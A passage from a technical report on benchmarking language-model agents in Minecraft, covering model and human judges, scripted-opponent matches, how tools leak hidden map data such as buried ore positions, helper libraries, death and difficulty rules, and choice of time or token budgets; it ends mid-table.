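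Merging variants only partly solves the problem, since stairs and slabs of different kinds of stone still count separately. GLM 5.3 Flash obtained a diamond in 20% of its collecting runs and DeepSeek in 2%, yet GLM finished with 69.0 item types and DeepSeek with 118.7. Nearly all of the difference came from items made from surface materials, of which DeepSeek had 75.5 types and GLM 27.7. Whether DeepSeek did better depends on whether the experimenter values variety in crafting or success underground, so a report should give the count for each group of items and the total.

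### A model that watches the recording

A program cannot easily check whether an agent has built a snow golem or decorated a cave. For such tasks, Zheng and colleagues have GPT-4o judge a recording of the run. It first writes criteria for the task under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity. It then receives one frame out of every 30, or one every 1.5 seconds, cites evidence for each criterion and gives a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. When the researchers had both GPT-4o and people judge 30 samples, GPT-4o cost about an eighth as much and took about a fifth of the time.

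The researchers report an average F1 score of 91.5% for the judge's agreement with people across the six headings. This score combines how many of the judge's picks are right with how many of the right answers it finds. To measure it, they collected 500 recordings of 60 tasks and asked 20 expert players which of two recordings of the same task was better. The players could also call a tie or say that both were bad. The researchers kept only the 236 pairs in which the players had named a winner, and checked whether GPT-4o gave that recording the higher score. For progress, the heading closest to success, the F1 score is 84%. By type of task, it ranges from 100% for survival and exploration to 73% for mining and 62% for crafting, where small details matter.

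Leaving out the ties removes many of the close pairs, which are the hardest to judge and matter most when two agents are nearly equal. A second test included all kinds of recordings. People and GPT-4o scored recordings one at a time, and their progress scores had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between two people was 0.83. GPT-4o therefore agrees with a person almost as well as another person does, which is a good result, but the 0.83 also means that people disagree about how well an agent has done.

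The judge's remaining errors can change which agent appears better. Suppose A truly does better than B on 55 of 100 tasks and worse on the other 45. If the judge picks the wrong winner 16% of the time at random, A wins 53.4 comparisons on average, and in about one experiment out of seven the judge puts B ahead. Using more tasks reduces this risk, but it doesn't help if the errors favour one agent. If the judge wrongly gives B 16% of A's wins and makes no other mistakes, B leads by 53.8 to 46.2 on average, and it would lead by the same proportion with 10,000 tasks.

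Gaps between real agents can be much smaller than that. On the hard version of Zheng and colleagues' standard set of 100 tasks, STEVE-1 and the basic version of Video PreTraining were effectively tied, with progress scores of 23.1% and 23.0%. If the judge scored each task once, raising the score of one recording by one step would add 0.25 percentage points to an agent's average, more than twice the gap.

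Before relying on a model as judge, an experimenter should have people score a sample of recordings from the same experiment, including close cases, and check whether the model's errors affect all the agents equally. The judge shouldn't know which agent made a recording.

### People who compare recordings

Researchers test automatic judges against human raters, who are still the best choice for some tasks. In the 2022 BASALT competition, agents had to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen a pair of farm animals beside a village house, or build a new house in the style of the village. Such attempts are hard to score individually. For example, it is unclear how many points a half-built pen deserves. The organisers instead showed raters two recordings of the same task, both starting from the same point in the same world, and asked which player did better.

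The organisers recruited 65 crowd workers who had passed a quiz on Minecraft. The workers made 3,049 comparisons, which took about five minutes each and 274 hours in total. The comparisons cost $14,849, or nearly $5 each.

TrueSkill, a rating method that Microsoft developed for online games, turned these choices into a ranking. It keeps two numbers for each agent: an estimate of its skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. The probability that A beats B is

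P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β stands for the luck in a single comparison. After each comparison, the winner's estimate rises, the loser's falls and both uncertainties normally shrink. With the customary starting values of 25 for skill and 8.3 for uncertainty, the winner of a first comparison moves to about 29 and the loser to about 21. An unexpected result changes the estimates more than an expected one. BASALT also used the uncertainties to choose which pair to show next, so that the raters' time went to the comparisons that would teach the organisers most. The older Elo system, which chess players use, has no measure of uncertainty.

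The ranking doesn't show whether anybody completed the task. One rater preferred a player who hadn't made a waterfall because the other player couldn't climb the mountain. To address this, BASALT also had raters answer factual questions, such as whether the player had found and entered a cave. The comparisons also included recordings of two human players and an agent that acted randomly. An agent's rating is more informative when compared with the ratings of the humans and the random agent.

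### Matches against scripted opponents

Agents can also play against each other, which gives a clear winner without a rater. Schipper and colleagues set up two-minute matches between two teams of two characters. In Mushroom War, a team earns points by harvesting mushrooms in its own area and can destroy the other team's mushrooms. In Dash & Dine, teams farm, cook and deliver food. Each game has five scripted opponents, including one that does nothing. A full test consists of five matches in a row against each opponent, repeated three times, for a total of 150 matches across the two games.

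The researchers report the team's average points, the average difference in points, the win rate (counting a draw as half a win) and sabotage. Sabotage is the number of points the opponent usually scores against an idle team, minus what it scored in the actual matches. The table compares their agent, TactiCrafter, with a simple agent that writes its code from one prompt before each match and an agent that acts at random.

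| Agent | Win rate | Point difference | Points | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TactiCrafter | 46% | −1.16 | 13.05 | 1.55 |
| Single prompt | 42% | −2.88 | 11.33 | 1.41 |
| Random actions | 15% | −13.66 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

TactiCrafter comes first on every measure, but its lead in win rate over the single prompt is six matches out of 150, which could easily be luck. Which version of TactiCrafter is best also depends on the measure. The full agent has the highest win rate, by a small margin, but a version without the module that models opponents' tactics sabotages them more (2.32 against 1.55). A third version, without the module that learns cause and effect, has the best point difference. An experimenter who chose the measure after seeing these results could recommend any of the three.

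A match score also depends on which opponents the agent has already played. After five matches against one opponent, TactiCrafter won 47% of its next matches against the same opponent and 38% against a different one. Experimenters therefore have to decide whether an agent keeps its memory when the opponent changes, and use the same rule and the same order of opponents for every agent.

The arena can favour one side too. In Dash & Dine, the sweet berry bushes are closer to the blue team, and the agents under test played as red. They all faced the same handicap, so comparing them is fair in that respect, but their win rates probably understate how well they play. Playing each match twice with the sides swapped would remove the problem.

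Finally, a win rate depends on the opponents. The best script in Dash & Dine harvests sweet berries, and it beats every other script except one that replaces the berry bushes with potatoes. Adding more scripts that plant potatoes would lower the berry harvester's ranking, even if it played the same way. Results for each opponent should therefore appear beside the average.

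## Fixing what the agent may see and do

A diamond in an agent's inventory does not show how the agent found the ore. The agent may have searched caves for half an hour, or one of its tools may have read the ore's position from the game's data and walked the character straight to it. An experimenter therefore has to decide what the agent may know about the world and how much help it gets, and apply those limits to the agent's tools as well as its model.

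### How a tool finds buried ore

A Minecraft server sends each player the map around the character in *chunks*, columns of 16 by 16 blocks that run the full height of the world. A human player sees only the surfaces drawn on the screen. A program that uses Mineflayer receives the same chunks as data and can search all of them, including blocks inside solid rock.

Voyager's mining routine, mineBlock, calls a Mineflayer function that searches the loaded blocks and returns the positions of those with a given name, such as diamond ore, within 32 blocks. mineBlock then passes the positions to a plugin, which takes the character to each block and collects it. The routine never checks whether the character could see the block. A sphere with a radius of 32 blocks contains about 137,000 blocks, while a character in a tunnel sees little more than the walls.

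Exploration uses the same search. In an example that Wang and colleagues give GPT-4, the character looks for iron by moving downward until the search returns an ore. It can stop as soon as ore comes within range, even if the ore is behind rock.

Wang and colleagues recognised that a search of the map can go too far. In their prompt, they instruct GPT-4 to keep the search distance at 32 blocks and add "Do not cheat." Mohan Doss and colleagues forbid scans beyond the loaded chunks, which they treat as a practical proxy for line of sight, and invalidate any run that breaks the rule. Both rules limit distance, but they still let an agent find ore sealed in rock ten blocks below its character's feet.

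Yi and colleagues argue that a tool like mineBlock is part of the agent under test. In mineBlock, a handwritten routine with access to hidden data decides which block to walk to, so the score measures the model plus whatever its tools read.

### Where hidden facts enter

Facts about the world can reach an agent in three ways. The harness can include them in the model's prompt, as Voyager does with its list of nearby blocks. The model can retrieve them, for example by writing a program that searches the map and prints the result. A tool can also read them while it carries out an action.

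Yi and colleagues read the released code of five systems that rely on handwritten tools, but did not run it. They checked, on each point, whether the code limits the agent to what its character could perceive. Two of the systems have not been described yet in this report. MP5 is a 2024 agent that asks a vision model about the current screen image, and MineLand is a 2024 simulator for groups of agents with limited senses. In the table, "open" means that the code lets hidden facts through.

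| System | Pushed into the prompt | Asked for by the model | Read inside tools | Search range of tools, in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | open | open | open | 32 |
| Odyssey | open | no such channel | open | 32 |
| MP5 | limited | limited | open | 5 |
| ADAM | limited | no such channel | open | 32 |
| MineLand | limited | open, apart from an instruction in the prompt | open | 48 |

All five leave the tools unspecified, and ADAM shows how easy this is to overlook. Its model works from written descriptions of screenshots, and *ADAM* describes the agent as playing without "omniscient metadata", meaning data a player could not observe. But when the model chooses an action such as gathering a log, the code behind the action searches the loaded map for the nearest log.

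MP5 searches only a small grid of blocks around the character, but the grid includes blocks hidden behind others. Its developers released only part of their interface code, so the entry for its tools is based on that part. Agents such as JARVIS-1 don't get information about hidden blocks this way, because a trained controller finds its targets in the screen image.

### The same agent under two rules

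To measure how much the hidden facts help an agent, Yi and colleagues built EviCraft, a program that runs inside the Minecraft server and controls the agent's access to the world. An agent can learn about the world only through EviCraft's records and pictures from the character's viewpoint. EviCraft's tools use the same records to choose targets and routes. The experimenter changes only the rule for what enters the records.

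Under *perception-grounded access*, a block enters the records when the character sees or touches it. EviCraft traces lines from the character's eyes in all directions, up to 64 blocks, and records the first solid surface each line meets. It removes a block from the records after 400 ticks (20 seconds) without a new sighting. Under *loaded-state access*, the records contain everything in the chunks around the character, out to four chunks in each direction, as for an ordinary Mineflayer agent.

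Yi and colleagues tested the barrier with pairs of worlds that differ only in something the character has not seen. In one test, diamond ore lies behind a wall, at a different position in each world. A script asks for diamond ore and calls the collecting tool. In both worlds, it gets no record and mines nothing under perception-grounded access, but mines the ore under loaded-state access. In another test, the character sees a sheep, a wall goes up between them, and someone then moves the sheep. The perception-grounded tool heads for the old position and fails, while the loaded-state tool goes to the sheep.

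The main experiment used one harness and six language models: Kimi K3.1 Pro, three mid-sized models (DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash), and the smaller Qwen 3.8 27B and Qwen 3.5 9B. Under each rule, each model played five runs in each of ten worlds, and each run lasted one hour of game time. The table gives average scores on a 300-point ladder of milestones toward the End portal. A diamond is worth 150 points on this ladder.

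| Model | Perception-grounded | Loaded-state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 | +43.6 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 | +37.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 | +40.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 | +32.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 | +35.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 | +10.0 |

Five of the models gained between 32.2 and 43.6 points from loaded-state access. Qwen 3.5 9B gained 10.0, and the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. It rarely reached iron, and knowing where the diamonds are doesn't help an agent that can't make the iron pickaxe needed to mine them.

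Access affected scores more than the choice between the mid-sized models and the strongest one, Kimi. With perception-grounded access, Kimi led the three mid-sized models by 14.8 to 18.0 points. Loaded-state access raised those three models' scores by 32.2 to 40.0 points, which put them all above Kimi's perception-grounded score. Qwen 3.8 27B, which is smaller than all three, scored 157.8 with loaded-state access, while Kimi scored 154.4 with perception-grounded access. A reader who found these two scores in separate papers with different interfaces would wrongly conclude that Qwen plays better than Kimi.

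Most of the mid-sized models' drop in performance under perception grounding came at the diamond, which they reached in 32% to 40% of perception-grounded runs and 76% to 94% of loaded-state runs. They had little trouble with iron, which is common and often exposed in caves, and they got an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of perception-grounded runs. The typical run did so with more than 43 of its 60 minutes left, so the agents usually had time to look for diamonds. Doubling DeepSeek's budget helped only a little.

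Kimi got further before running into the same difficulty. With perception-grounded access, it reached diamond in 72% of runs but obsidian in only 12%, and it never entered the Nether. With loaded-state access, it reached obsidian in 82% of runs and the Nether in 52%.

### Searching, one stage at a time

A whole run tests many abilities at once, and an agent that gets the iron pickaxe late has less time for everything after it. Yi and colleagues therefore split the route into eleven stages and had DeepSeek attempt each one separately, 30 times under each rule, starting with the equipment that the stage requires.

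Perception-grounded and loaded-state agents performed almost equally well when they didn't have to search. In the five stages that involve gathering visible materials, crafting, or building a portal from obsidian already in the inventory, DeepSeek succeeded in 148 of 150 perception-grounded attempts and 149 of 150 loaded-state attempts. In the five stages that require finding iron, diamonds, obsidian, a fortress or the End portal, it succeeded in 41 of 150 perception-grounded attempts and 125 of 150 loaded-state attempts. GLM showed a similar gap in the search stages, with 29 perception-grounded successes and 105 loaded-state successes.

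In the diamond stage, DeepSeek succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts with perception-grounded access and in all 30 with loaded-state access. The typical character travelled 163 blocks with perception-grounded access and 66 with loaded-state access. Human volunteers working from the same perception-grounded records completed the stage in 22 of 30 attempts, so the search was possible. In the fortress stage, the extra time spent searching probably led to more deaths, as 19 of the 30 perception-grounded attempts ended in death, compared with 7 with loaded-state access.

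In the remaining stage, getting powder from blazes, the agent started in a fortress with weapons and armour. It succeeded in 2 attempts under perception-grounded access and 7 under loaded-state access, and died in all the others. Knowing the blazes' hidden locations let the agent reach them sooner, but it still had to defeat them.

### Which part of the access matters

The two rules differ in more than line of sight. Loaded-state access reaches further and never forgets a block while its chunk remains loaded. To find out which difference mattered, Yi and colleagues ran ablations, which change one part of the set-up and leave the rest as it was. They expressed each result as the share of the gap that the change closed:

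R = (score after the change − perception-grounded score) / (loaded-state score − perception-grounded score)

In one ablation they removed only the line-of-sight test, so the character could see through rock. DeepSeek's score rose from 139.6 to 174.2. The full gap was 37.2 points, so R is 34.6 / 37.2, or 93%. For GLM, R was 96%.

DeepSeek kept 98% of its advantage when the researchers limited loaded-state access to a sphere of 32 blocks, the search distance that Voyager's prompt presents as the honest one. Memory length mattered a little, but only when it was very short. Making the agent forget blocks after 4 seconds instead of 20 lowered the score by 13.6 points, while a longer or even permanent memory didn't reliably change it.

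The other main ablation still limited the prompt and the model's own queries to what the agent could perceive, and let only the tools read the loaded map. ADAM and MP5 have roughly this setup, although their tools and ranges differ.

| Access | DeepSeek: score | DeepSeek: runs with a diamond | GLM: score | GLM: runs with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-grounded throughout | 139.6 | 32% | 136.4 | 32% |
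| Loaded-state in tools only | 165.6 | 80% | 168.0 | 88% |
| Perception-grounded, no line-of-sight test | 174.2 | 86% | 167.4 | 76% |
| Loaded-state throughout | 176.8 | 90% | 168.6 | 76% |

Opening only the tools recovered 70% of the gap for DeepSeek and 98% for GLM. These estimates are rough, with uncertainty ranges of 48% to 92% for DeepSeek and 81% to 121% for GLM. GLM's 98% also combines two opposite effects. With only its tools open, it reached the diamond more often than with full access, but obsidian and the Nether less often. Still, restricting what the model reads leaves most of the advantage in place.

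Much of this comes from a single tool, a tunnelling action that digs until it meets a given type of block. With the tools open, DeepSeek called it 851 times, and 737 of those calls returned the coordinates of a target before the character had broken any blocks. Making only this lookup perception-grounded cut the recovered share of the gap from 70% to 48%. Experimenters therefore have to check the messages that tools return as well as the actions they take, because an agent that is given a target's coordinates may not need to search for it at all.

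### When the missing item doesn't block the way

Hidden facts matter less when an agent can work around not knowing them. In Yi and colleagues' collecting task, access to the loaded state raised the number of types collected by 13.9 to 35.1 (12% to 37%) for five of the models and made no difference for Qwen 3.5 9B.

The gain came mostly from hard-to-find items. For the five stronger models, the number of item types that depend on ores and other deep materials rose by 27% to 93%, and the number that depend on creatures or treasure rose by 52% to 69%. The number of types of natural surface blocks, such as sand and logs, rose by 7% to 15%. For items made from surface materials, the change ranged from a 5% loss to a 20% gain.

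DeepSeek was the model that lost little without loaded-state access. With access, it made more buckets and iron tools but fewer kinds of stone slabs and stairs, probably because it spent the time underground. Without access, agents dug blindly 2.2 to 22.8 times as often, and much of their item list was things they could make from materials nearby. A collecting task therefore partly hides a weakness in searching, but the milestones toward the End expose it, because an agent without a diamond pickaxe has few ways to get past that stage.

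### How far the result extends

Yi and colleagues state several limits. Ordinary Mineflayer agents can't run in EviCraft unchanged because their code needs the loaded chunks, so the experiment reproduces the kind of access those agents have in a different harness. That harness lacks an automatic curriculum and growing skill library like Voyager's, and a separate planner and critic like Odyssey's. An agent with a better search strategy might lose less. The single-stage tests cover one world and two models.

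The researchers also ran DeepSeek in a plain loop that calls one tool at a time, with no written programs, stored plans or prepared skills. In this setup, loaded-state access added 43.6 points with the original harness's abilities and 55.2 points with a more basic set of tools, so the main result doesn't depend on one way of organising the agent.

Perception-grounded access also gives the agent more information than real sight would. The character sees in every direction, even in complete darkness, and identifies every block correctly. When the researchers narrowed DeepSeek's view to a 110-degree cone, about what the screen image covers, DeepSeek lost another 12.8 points and reached a diamond in only 10% of its runs. Reading the loaded map therefore probably gives a larger advantage over working from a camera than the main experiment suggests.

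### Helper functions

Agents can get help from prepared routines as well as from access to hidden facts. Yi and colleagues' harness gave every model the same 46 abilities, 16 of them built from several simpler steps, and the same seven written guides to jobs such as mining ore and finding a fortress. When comparing agents from different laboratories, we usually can't assume they had the same abilities and guides.

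Wang and colleagues measured how much a skill library can help an agent. They gave agents four unfamiliar tasks in a new world: make a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and fill a bucket with lava. Each agent had three attempts at each task. AutoGPT, a general program that splits a goal into smaller ones, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in 4 with the skill library that Voyager had built up while playing. Voyager succeeded in all 12 with its library. Without it, Voyager succeeded in 11 but needed more prompting iterations.

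Voyager's model wrote its own skill library, so the library is partly evidence of the model's ability, whereas people wrote Odyssey's. Without Odyssey's library, Liu and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model could write hardly any working code. With it, they report, the same model beat Voyager running on GPT-4o-mini in most combat tasks. That result is useful to someone who wants a cheap agent that fights well, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is better at planning or programming.

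Adding helper routines doesn't always raise an agent's score. In the plain loop, DeepSeek scored higher with the basic tools than with the 46 abilities, by 7.2 points under perception-grounded access and 18.8 under loaded-state access. A long list of routines may lead a model to rely on them when a more direct action would work. The researchers warn against comparing scores across these set-ups, so this is only a hint, but it is a good reason to test a helper library instead of assuming that it helps.

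Papers should at least publish every routine the agent starts with, including its code, and say who wrote it. Counting routines is not enough, because Voyager's mineBlock and Odyssey's mineDiamond are each one function but do very different amounts of work.

### Difficulty, death and travel

Minecraft has four difficulty settings. Peaceful has no hostile monsters, so there are no blazes or blaze rods. Monsters do more damage on Normal than on Easy, and more again on Hard. Hunger can kill a character on Hard, but on Easy it stops draining health at the halfway point. Faldor and colleagues used Easy, as did Yi and colleagues. In Faldor and colleagues' run, the agent killed the dragon with 2.5 of its 20 health points left, so the same fight on a harder setting could well have ended in another death.

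The rule for what happens after a death matters even more in long tasks. Faldor and colleagues' four agents died 605 times in about 27 hours, or roughly once every 11 minutes per player. The run kept the normal rule that dead characters drop their items. One agent burned to death carrying twelve blaze powder. Another drowned carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, and a teammate picked them up two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. If characters had kept their inventories, neither death would have put those items at risk.

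Wang and colleagues let Voyager's characters keep their inventories after dying so that exploration could continue uninterrupted. This is reasonable for studying how an agent learns new skills but a poor choice for testing survival, because an agent that attacks monsters recklessly loses almost nothing by dying. The harness also recovers the crafting table and furnace after each program, so the agent doesn't have to retrieve them or make new ones.

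Whether characters respawn after death is a separate setting. Ending the run at the first death gives a clean test of survival but leaves most of the budget unused if the agent dies early. In Yi and colleagues' iron stage, DeepSeek with perception-grounded access made an iron pickaxe in only 15 of 30 attempts when the stage ended at the first death or after ten minutes of game time. In the full one-hour runs, where characters respawned, 92% got one. The shorter time limit also contributed to the difference, but 9 of the 15 failures were deaths.

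Teleporting removes the journey and its dangers, and commands that create items remove the work of getting them. Mohan Doss and colleagues ban both, along with reading the world's seed, from which a program could calculate where things are. Faldor and colleagues disabled cheat commands and confirmed from the saved programs that no agent had used a server command. Checking the saved programs is worth copying because it can reveal commands that a wrong setting let through.

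An agent can use death to travel even without commands. In the End, Faldor and colleagues' agents deliberately jumped into the void to return to their beds in the Overworld, a shortcut that human players also take. Under the normal rules, they lost whatever they carried. Letting agents keep their items after death also makes travel easier, because they could then return home from anywhere in the game without losing anything.

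### Text or a camera view

Because text gives exact block names and coordinates, it is easier to use than images for mining and crafting, even when the harness removes everything hidden from view. For building, images can be more useful. Voyager doesn't attempt building on its own, but it built a Nether portal and a house when people looked at the screen and told it what was wrong with the structure. With a camera, an agent could notice such errors itself if its model interprets images well.

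An agent can also receive both text and pictures. Yi and colleagues gave all six models text records and let them request pictures from the character's viewpoint. This is practical, but the report then has to state both channels, since a text list may well include buried ore that a picture can't show.

### When a shared interface is fair

Developers of tool-based agents can argue that any interface is fair as long as all the agents use it. If every model can locate buried diamonds, none has an advantage, and the best one should still come first.

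Yi and colleagues' results largely support this for ranking models. In the collecting task, the six models finished in the same order under both rules. On the ladder toward the End, only DeepSeek and Qwen 3.8 Flash changed places, and they were less than two points apart under each rule. Kimi came first under both rules.

The sizes of the gaps did change. In the collecting task, Kimi's lead over DeepSeek grew from 18.1 types of item to 39.3 with loaded-state access. The ranking of harnesses was also less stable. With perception-grounded access, DeepSeek scored 12.6 points higher in the original harness than in the plain loop with basic tools. With loaded-state access, it scored 5.4 points lower in the original harness, though that difference could be due to chance. A developer who compared the two harnesses only with loaded-state access would still have missed the original harness's clear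 advantage with perception-grounded access.

Giving all the agents the same interface can make a comparison between them fair, but it doesn't justify claims about what they can do. If they all receive the coordinates of the ore, the experiment can't show that any of them is good at exploring. How fast Liu and colleagues' scripted skills get a diamond is a good measure of their library but a very poor measure of search, because the library's tools find ore through rock.

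Loaded-state access is still reasonable for studying planning or fighting in the later game. Under perception-grounded access, most agents stop progressing around the diamond stage, so experiments provide almost no evidence about how they handle the Nether. A study that lets the tools find the materials should describe the agents as planning and fighting with the search done for them.

A prompt is a weak place to put any of these rules because a model can ignore it. A rule inside one agent's code needs a new check for every other agent. The rule is safest in the program that connects all the agents to the game, where code written by a model can't get around it. If that is too much work, the experimenter can at least report the access allowed at each of the three points, as Yi and colleagues recommend, along with the helper functions, the difficulty setting and the rules on death and commands.

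## Setting the budget for a run

Agents that have to search for what they need often run out of time. In DeepSeek's single-stage tests with perception-grounded access, 109 attempts to find a hidden target failed, and Yi and colleagues count 76 of those failures as timeouts. The choice of limit therefore affects the score. Experimenters can set the limit in prompting iterations, game time, real time, tokens or money, and two agents that use equal amounts of one can use very different amounts of the others.

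### What each unit counts

The table lists the common units and the agents that look best under each one.

| Unit | What it counts | Agents that look best |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting iterations | Requests for an action or program, each with its result | Those that write long programs or call the model several times per request |
| Game time, with the world paused while the model thinks | Actions only | Slow thinkers, and teams |
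| Real time, with the world running | Thinking and acting | Fast models, and teams |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | Large models with short prompts |
| Money | Tokens at the provider's price | Cheap models |

Voyager's experiments measure the budget in prompting iterations, and one iteration can cover a lot of work. Among its published skills, one program mines ten blocks of cobbled deepslate, a rock found far underground. Another builds a furnace if the character has none and smelts five pieces of iron, and the smelting alone takes a minute of game time. A third makes a fishing rod if necessary, finds water, walks to it and catches five fish. Each program takes one iteration if it works the first time, while an agent that gives one instruction at a time could need a dozen iterations to catch five fish.

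The number of iterations also doesn't show how often the harness calls the model. Voyager makes at least two calls per iteration, plus more to choose tasks. Wang and colleagues compared it with ReAct, a simpler method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Their version of ReAct had no critic or curriculum, so Voyager got more computation for the same number of iterations. Voyager's claimed speed-ups over other agents are also measured in iterations, so they don't show how many hours or dollars it saved.

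Tokens are closer to the amount of work a model does, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The total also depends heavily on the harness's memory. Suppose that each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record of a run and that the harness sends the whole record with every request. Turn n then costs 2,000 × n tokens of input, and 100 turns cost

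2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens.

A harness that sends only the latest ten turns would use about 1.9 million tokens. Under a token limit, the first agent would stop much earlier, even if both played equally well up to that point.

Money is the budget unit that matters most to whoever pays for the agent, and using it can also change the comparison between models. GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5 when Wang and colleagues tested Voyager. They compared the normal version with one that used GPT-3.5 to write the programs but kept GPT-4 for choosing tasks and checking results. The normal version found 5.7 times as many types of item in the same number of iterations. With the same amount of money, the cheaper version could have run for more iterations, and the gap might have been smaller.

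Token prices change, so a cost in dollars is hard to reproduce a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* estimates that the tokens for the dragon run cost $520, or about $19 an hour for the team. If a report gives the input and output token counts for each model, readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

Under any time limit, a team can make more model calls than a single agent. In 27 hours and 14 minutes, the four agents of Faldor and colleagues wrote 646, 727, 735 and 675 programs. The busiest agent wrote 27 an hour, and the team wrote 102. If each program counts as one iteration, the team would have reached Voyager's limit of 160 iterations in about 94 minutes, while one agent working at the average pace of the four would have taken more than six hours.

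The team also had four characters in the world at once, so its run contained nearly 109 player-hours. A single agent that gets 27 hours has a quarter of that playing time. If it gets 109 hours, it can match the total, but it still can't gather food in one place while fighting in another. Researchers who compare a team with a single agent should say whether the two had the same number of hours or the same total number of calls, and ideally test both.

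### Limits in four experiments

Wang and colleagues stopped Voyager's main runs after 160 iterations and its attempts at unfamiliar tasks in a new world after 50. These limits suited their question of how much the agent learned from each round of feedback. The limits don't fix how long the character plays, because that depends on the programs the agent writes.

In *JARVIS-1*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) set fixed amounts of game time for an agent that works from screen images. Wood, stone and iron tasks get 12,000 steps, or ten minutes at 20 steps per second, and gold and diamond tasks get 36,000, or half an hour. They based these limits on the average time human players need for each task.

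The average time human players take is a sensible starting point for a time limit, since it adjusts the limit to the difficulty of the task. But if about half of players take longer than the average, that limit would fail about half of the people who can do the task. Twice the average, or the time within which nine in ten players finish, would better show whether an agent can do the task at all.

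*WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) limits both time and replanning. Its agent, which learns rules about the game by comparing its predictions with what happened, gets ten minutes and a maximum number of *replanning rounds*, meaning returns to the same task with a revised plan. A run ends when the agent reaches either limit or its character dies. An agent that plans badly may use up its rounds before its time, while one that travels a lot may run out of time first. Recording which limit ended each run would distinguish these failures.

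Zhou and colleagues also assign every failed run the maximum number of replanning rounds and the maximum token cost. This prevents an agent that walks into lava in the first minute from looking economical. However, it also means that the cost figures partly repeat the success rate. Suppose two agents each use 20,000 tokens when they succeed, and the maximum is 100,000. One succeeds in 70% of its runs and the other in 50%:

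0.7 × 20,000 + 0.3 × 100,000 = 44,000 tokens

0.5 × 20,000 + 0.5 × 100,000 = 60,000 tokens

The better agent appears to need only 73% of the other's tokens, although both use the same number in each successful run. Zhou and colleagues report that WALL-E succeeds 15–30% more often than its rivals and uses 60–80% of their tokens. Some of that saving probably comes from the rule for counting tokens in failed runs. Reporting the average number of tokens used in successful runs and the number actually used in failed runs would show how much.

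EviCraft has the most exact clock of the four. The program that runs the world counts ticks and stops the game after exactly 72,000 (an hour) on the route to the End portal and 144,000 (two hours) in the collecting task. The world advances only while a tool carries out an action, while the agent chooses to wait, or while the character is dead or respawning. Asking for information takes no game time, and neither do the gaps between two actions in the same program.

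### Stopping the world while the model thinks

EviCraft pauses the game clock. *Fabric Mods Install*, a set of installation notes for another agent, which runs on GPT-4, lists an add-on that pauses the server while the agent waits for a reply. Whether the world pauses or keeps running can reverse the result of a comparison.

In an invented example, two agents have ten minutes to complete a task. Agent A thinks for 5 seconds before each action and needs 30 actions. Agent B thinks for 40 seconds but chooses better actions, so it needs only 20. Every action takes 10 seconds to carry out.

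| | Time used, world paused | Time used, world running |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Agent B | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 16 minutes 40 seconds |

With the world paused, both agents succeed and B is faster. With the world running, A succeeds and B doesn't finish.

B would also be in more danger. A character underwater has about 15 seconds of air and then loses a tenth of its full health every second, so it drowns after about 25 seconds. B could drown while working out a single plan, even a correct one. A monster next to the character would have 40 seconds to attack it. If the world pauses while B thinks, neither can happen, and B's care is purely an advantage.

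Pausing the game while a model thinks suits a study of how well models decide. It also removes differences unrelated to the agent, such as server load or connection speed. In Yi and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K3.1 Pro ran through a commercial service, while the researchers ran the other models on their own hardware. If the game had kept running while the models were thinking, Kimi's score would have depended partly on how busy the service was.

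The drawback is that time spent thinking does not count against the agent's budget. EviCraft allows a model up to 65,536 output tokens per request. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a reply of that length would take almost 22 minutes, longer than a full Minecraft day. An agent that needs this long to plan could not play alongside a person, however high its score.

Some abilities matter only while the world keeps running. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TickingCollabBench, a benchmark for teams whose members have different skills and must work together as events unfold. Its tasks have strict real-time limits, and a team that responds too slowly can fail, so pausing the world would remove what the benchmark is meant to measure.

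An experimenter who wants time pressure that doesn't depend on how busy the server is could advance the world by a fixed amount for each token the model writes. For example, the world might advance by 20 ticks for every 50 tokens, however long the reply took. Long deliberation would then use up game time, and another laboratory could reproduce the rule. But the rate is arbitrary, and a model that splits text into more tokens would lose more game time writing the same text. Where money allows, it's simpler to run the agents with and without time pressure and report both results.

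### What more time achieves

Yi and colleagues tested whether a longer run would make up for having only perception-grounded access. They gave DeepSeek two hours instead of one on the route to the End portal. The share of runs that reached a diamond rose from 32% to 46%. The average score rose by 7.4 points (uncertainty range 4.0 to 10.8), but was still 29.8 points below DeepSeek's score with loaded-state access and one hour. Only 2% of runs reached obsidian, the same share as before, and none entered the Nether.

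The second hour was less productive than the first, even though most agents already had an iron pickaxe when it began. Of the 68% of runs without a diamond after one hour, roughly a fifth found one in the next (14 of 68 percentage points). One likely reason is that the runs still searching were in harder worlds or had dug in poor places. If a fifth of the remaining runs found a diamond in each later hour, DeepSeek would need nine or ten hours of play to get one in 90% of its runs. It reached that share in one hour with loaded-state access. This extrapolates from only two points, but it shows why a somewhat longer budget could not have closed the gap.

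Extra time can help one agent much more than another. Wang, Cai and colleagues ran JARVIS-1 on the diamond pickaxe task for up to an hour and compared it with a version of Video PreTraining that had been trained on this task over 1.4 million attempts.

| Share of runs with a diamond pickaxe | After 20 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| JARVIS-1 | 6.2% | 12.5% |
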